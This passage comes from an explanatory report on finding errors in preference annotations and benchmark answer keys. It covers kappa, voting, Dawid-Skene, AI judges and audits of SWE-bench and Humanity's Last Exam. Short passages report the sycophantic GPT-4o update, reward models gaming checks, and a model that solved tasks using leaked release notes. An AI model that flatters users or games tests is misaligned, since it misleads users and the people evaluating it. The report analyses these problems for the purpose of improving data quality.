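The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The user trial could hardly have caught the sycophancy, because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings as the new reward. If users like being flattered, a more flattering model will do well both in training and in the trial.

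The incident is strong evidence that a developer can release a sycophantic model while its usual measures improve, but it doesn't prove that thumbs-up data was the main cause. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes only the user ratings, and it is cautious about how much each change contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to train on such data at all. OpenAI still calls the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both can be right if developers use the ratings to find bad answers and have someone other than the user decide what a better answer would be.

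## Finding and correcting annotation errors

Suppose the developer of the legal assistant has bought 1,000 comparisons, each between two legal answers. The cheapest check is whether two people who judged the same pair agree. The data team can then collect more labels for each pair, estimate how reliable each annotator is, and look for biases that the annotators share. The team should check its tests the same way, because errors in an answer key can lead it to buy the wrong data next.

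### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. It can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators each choose the first answer 80% of the time. If they chose without reading anything, both would pick the first answer on 64% of pairs and the second on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

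κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the two annotators agree on 85% of pairs, and chance would produce 68% agreement, kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.53. If each had chosen the first answer half the time, chance would produce 50% agreement, and the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.70.

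No single cut-off suits every task. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) requires a kappa above 0.6 for the category labels in a planned audit, so 0.53 would fail. A low kappa is a reason to read the disagreements, some of which may reflect taste rather than error. In this example, the 80% figure may be a bigger warning than the kappa. If the team shuffled the order of the answers, the better one should come first only about half the time, so both annotators probably favour whichever answer they read first.

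### Asking several people

The next step is to have more people label each item and take the majority's answer. If three annotators each have a chance *p* of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%. Five annotators reach 94.2%. The team can get the three-person result with fewer labels by asking for a third only when the first two differ, which happens on 32% of items. That takes 2.32 labels per item on average.

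Majority voting helps much less when annotators share a bias. Suppose an outdated guide leads all of them to the same wrong answer on 10% of items, and each is right on 88.9% of the rest. Each annotator is still right 80% of the time overall, but a majority vote is right only 86.9% of the time with three annotators and 89.0% with five, and adding more cannot raise it above 90%.

Repeated expert review can also miss many errors. Three software engineers independently reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description. The 138 tasks were the most likely to be faulty, but even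 if all the others were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A majority vote counts a careful lawyer and a careless one equally. The usual alternative is a method that Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979 for working out patients' true responses from recorded answers, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts. It estimates the correct labels and the annotators' reliability together:

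1. Start with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority's.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these answers, and estimate how often the annotator gives each label for each true answer.
3. Recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to reliable annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that the true answer is *k* is proportional to

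*π*ₖ × Πₘ *c*ₘ(label given by *m* | *k*)

where *π*ₖ is how common answer *k* is, and *c*ₘ is the chance that annotator *m* gives that label when *k* is true.

Suppose one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first says an answer states the law correctly, and the other two disagree. If correct and incorrect answers are equally common, the odds that this answer is correct are (0.95/0.05) × (0.4/0.6)², or 8.4 to 1, so the method labels it correct despite the majority vote. The method can also account for annotators who make one kind of mistake more often than another. If an annotator approves 98% of correct answers but also 60% of incorrect ones, their rejection is much stronger evidence that an answer is incorrect than their approval is that it is correct.

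*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when annotators make different kinds of error. But with ten possible labels, the full version estimates 90 numbers for each annotator, and *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that it often overfits small datasets. The simplest version uses one number per annotator.

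The method also makes strong assumptions, which *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out. Annotators behave the same way throughout, their labels depend on an item only through its true answer, and their errors are independent once we know that answer. In practice, people get tired and some questions are harder than others. An extension called GLAD allows for difficulty by making the chance of a correct label

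1 / (1 + e^(−*αβ*))

where *α* is the annotator's skill and *β* is how easy the item is. An annotator with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time when *β* is 1, but only 55% of the time when *β* is 0.1.

Shared errors are a more serious problem. If three of five annotators rely on the same outdated guide, the initial majority answer is wrong on the affected items. The method may then rate those three as reliable and give less weight to the two who know the current law. Including items with trusted answers makes this less likely. The *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) started from 400 human-labelled items to estimate the reliability of two AI classifiers.

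*CROWDLAB* (2022) describes another option, which is to train a model on the labels and treat it as an additional annotator. The model can spot isolated mistakes, but it also learns any that are common in the data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) measured how much such a check can miss in a collection of scanned documents. Automatic detection put the error rate of the test labels at 2% to 6%. Human reviewers found that 11.8% were wrong or doubtful, and the automatic method had caught at most 23% of the wrong ones. The human review took seven annotators about two years.

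### Testing for a shared bias

To find a bias that all the annotators share, the team needs something to compare their judgements with. For questions of law, it can ask an expert to settle some items in advance and mix them in with the rest. It should then look at the direction of the errors as well as their number. Suppose the team writes pairs of answers to tenants' legal questions, where one answer agrees with the tenant and the other doesn't, and the tenant is right in half of the pairs. If annotators make 20 mistakes and 18 favour the answer that agrees with the tenant, chance is a poor explanation. If mistakes were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in 10,000.

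The team can use paired tests to measure annotators' preferences on length, tone and format, where no answer is correct. It makes two versions of an answer that differ in one feature, such as a bulleted list, and shows each version to different annotators alongside the same competing answer. If the plain version wins 50% of the time and the version with the list wins 60%, the list raises the win rate by 10 points. With 100 judgements of each version, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points, so the team would need roughly 400 of each to be confident that the list has an effect.

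Paired tests also work on reward models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the researchers removed personal details from answers or replaced them with neutral placeholders, and their reward models still picked the right answer more than 99% of the time. They also used RM-Bench, which varies the style of good and bad answers. An earlier Skywork model with 8 billion parameters chose correctly 74.2% of the time when the two styles matched, but only 49.3% when the worse answer had the more attractive style. The new model of the same size scored 95.0% and 86.5%, respectively.

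For the third comparison, the team could give the same pairs to different groups, such as lawyers who represent tenants and lawyers who represent landlords. If 70% of one group and 40% of the other prefer advice to contest an eviction, the average would hide a large difference. The comparison can't show which group is right, and close agreement is reassuring only if the groups are unlikely to share a bias. For example, both groups of lawyers might prefer cautious answers that a tenant can't use.

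### Checking for the effects of strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for a bias that could come and go with working conditions. They suspect that annotators under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. If a share *f* of labels comes from people in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing such an answer by *δ*, the overall preference shifts by

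*f* × *δ*

With *f* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.15, the shift is 3 percentage points. Shared working conditions would make this shift harder to measure. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

A company with its own records could check whether annotators' preferences drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their hypothesis would be weaker if the drift disappeared after controlling for topic, model version and changes to the instructions. They also designed a test that outsiders can run on finished models, using 200 prompts, some about trauma or loneliness and some neutral. The test measures features such as how early an answer offers support and how soon it turns to practical advice.

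The framework has not yet been tried on real data. The planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model trained partly on preference ratings from GPT-4o. Even a clear result would therefore show only that the measurements work, not that tired or distressed people caused the pattern. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and little comes from people who compare chatbot answers. For now, a developer can run a simpler check by placing similar known-answer pairs at the start and end of each session.

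### Combining people and models

Large collections take too long to check by hand, so some developers have people label a small part and use models to extend those judgements to the rest. Liu and colleagues did this with 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. The annotators could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves.

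In each of eight rounds, the researchers trained a reward model on labels from AI models and tested it on labels from people. They searched for new pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong, and had several AI models label them. The researchers also gave each AI model similar examples that people had already labelled. Reward models and AI judges then filtered the remaining millions of pairs without further human work.

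To compare methods, Liu and colleagues relabelled pairs from their human-checked collection and measured agreement with the original labels:

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

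If the first answer wins half the time, 87% agreement is a kappa of 0.74 and 77% agreement is a kappa of 0.54. AI models alone have a kappa of only 0.26 on subjective questions. Combining people and models clearly worked better than using either alone on objective questions, but on subjective questions it barely beat people alone until the researchers added similar examples.

These figures measure agreement with one team's labels, not accuracy. People made the original labels with AI help, which favours methods that also use AI. Annotators discarded pairs they couldn't decide on, so the hardest cases are missing. The examples in the last row came from the same human-checked collection, and close matches may have made the task easier.

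Training reward models on the labels gives better evidence. The average benchmark score was 71.0 at the start. It rose by 0.4 points with labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when annotators had notes on what a good answer should contain, and by 3.2 when they had the full instructions and tools. The datasets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the smallest gain could be noise. A team with a fixed budget may therefore gain more by improving its annotators' instructions and tools than by hiring more annotators.

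### Replacing people with AI judges or automatic checks

AI judges are cheap, and for some tasks they are better than the available people. Liu and colleagues found AI judges more reliable than their human annotators on maths and code, because few annotators were experts in every kind of problem. But the researchers also found strong biases in individual models, especially on questions with several good answers or none. The preference for flattery described earlier is one example.

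Using several copies of one judge does little about this. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues had five copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate medical risk scores and generally required four to agree. They warn that if the model consistently misreads a scoring rule, all five copies will make the same mistake.

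AI judges from different companies may make different mistakes, but they can also apply very different standards. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes a search for wrong labels in the test set of HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences. An automatic method flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs. One AI model confirmed 191 errors, at least two of three models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38. The estimated error rate therefore ranges from 0.4% to 2.2%, depending on how many judges have to agree.

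Automatic checks, such as running a program against a set of tests, don't depend on taste but introduce other biases. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed. Overly strict tests of this kind affected 35.5% of the tasks in OpenAI's second review, and another 18.8% had tests for features nobody had asked for. Weak tests have the opposite problem and let wrong solutions pass. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites earlier work in which additional tests exposed such solutions after HumanEval's original tests had accepted them.

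A model trained against such checks can learn to pass them without helping the user. For the legal assistant, a program could reliably confirm that a cited case exists, but rewarding citations alone would encourage answers full of real cases that don't help the tenant.

AI is more useful for finding suspicious items for people to examine. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found 83.3% of the known defects in a science benchmark when given only the benchmark's files, and 91.7% when it could also see a model's attempts. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compares AI and human reviewers on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while a separate panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken.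 The agents most often missed tests that were too weak.

### Errors in test sets

Well-known tests, including some written by experts, contain many errors. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions have errors. The model's developers audited 15 Arabic test sets and removed between 0.6% and 18.2% of the items from each.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. It accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left the other 689 unresolved. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the corrections. AI models helped with the checking, which may have biased some corrections towards answers that models tend to give.

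Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a way to use models' answers without trusting any one model. Normally, the stronger a model is, the more likely it is to choose the correct answer. If stronger models are less likely to choose the answer in the key, the key may be wrong. They write the chance that a model gives the key's answer as

*c* + (*d* − *c*) × *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

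where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how strongly ability matters, and *σ* is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A very weak model matches the key with probability *c* and a very strong one with probability *d*. For each question, they fit the formula once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0, and flag the question if *d* = 0 fits better.

They applied this to 114 models on seven benchmarks and flagged 874 questions. In one, the supposedly better answer was that Japanese women are expected to take the lead in business meetings. GPT-5.4, as the judge, rated 81% of the flagged questions wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Some errors came from older benchmarks and were copied into later ones without checking.

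| Test | Items | Result of the audit | Audit by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Arabic test sets | 69,168 | 5.3% removed | *Jais 3* |
| Seven preference and multiple-choice tests | 19,164 | 5% flagged | Land and Bikel |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | At least 16% flawed | OpenAI |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical scores) | 1,047 | At least 27% probably wrong | Ye and colleagues |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | About 30% broken | OpenAI |
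| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 46% revised, 28% uncertain | Zhai and colleagues |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a revised question may have had a correct answer all along, while a broken programming task may be impossible to pass. Several audits also looked mainly at questions that models got wrong. The Jais 3 team reviewed a question only if at least one of its strongest models missed it. If every model has learned the same outdated rule and the answer key uses it too, this method will miss the error.

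Errors in a test can also give reason to doubt a model's high score. On preference tests, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model agreed with 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel had flagged, compared with 38% for similar models. They flagged 32% of the questions in the hardest chat section of RM-Bench, where the model had scored so well. The model may have trained on data related to the tests, or its developers may have optimised too closely for them. Liu and colleagues did remove training examples that shared long runs of words with test prompts, but Land and Bikel could not inspect the data to find out more.

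### How a faulty test misdirects data collection

A team that chooses data by looking for low scores can mistake an error in the key for a weakness in the model. Suppose the legal assistant correctly answers 90% of questions about deadlines, but the key is out of date on a quarter of them. If its own mistakes never match the key, it will score 67.5%, and the team may decide to buy data about deadlines. It then tests two sources, the current statutes and an old guide with the same outdated rules as the key:

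| Training data | Questions answered correctly | Score on the faulty test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 90% | 67.5% |
| Current statutes | 100% | 75% |
| Outdated guide | 75% | 100% |

The test would lead the team to fix a small problem first and then choose the source that makes the model worse, and larger training runs would only confirm the mistake.

MedCalc-Bench shows how much label errors can lower a model's score. Its developers used GPT-4 to extract facts from patients' notes, then calculated the answers with scripts. Leading models scored 16 to 23 points lower on these labels than on those Ye and colleagues recalculated. When doctors independently worked out 50 of the most disputed answers, they agreed with 37 of the new labels and 10 of the old ones. A team relying on the original score could easily buy medical data for a skill its model already had.

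Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, rewarding one for matching the old labels and the other for matching the new ones. Measured against the doctors' 50 answers, both started at 28% accuracy. Late in training, the copy trained on the old labels averaged 38.4%, and the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9%. This is the best available evidence of the harm, though it concerns faulty labels used directly in training, not a faulty test used to decide which data to buy. It also compares single training runs on questions selected because the labels disagreed. On other medical tests, the new labels' advantage was about 1 point.

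Programming tests can also mislead a team by making training data that contains the answers look better than it is. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case the model's reasoning drew on release notes for the software. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after its own audit. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, so if about 30% of the tasks are broken, the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or remembered solutions.

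Before buying data to fix a low score, a team should therefore have an expert answer a sample of the questions without seeing the answer key. The sample should include some questions that the model got right, since the key and the model can both be wrong in the same way. At half an hour per question and the $141 hourly rate for law work, checking 50 questions would cost about $3,500 before the vendor's markup. That is far less than the $635,000 estimated earlier for 1,000 model answers.
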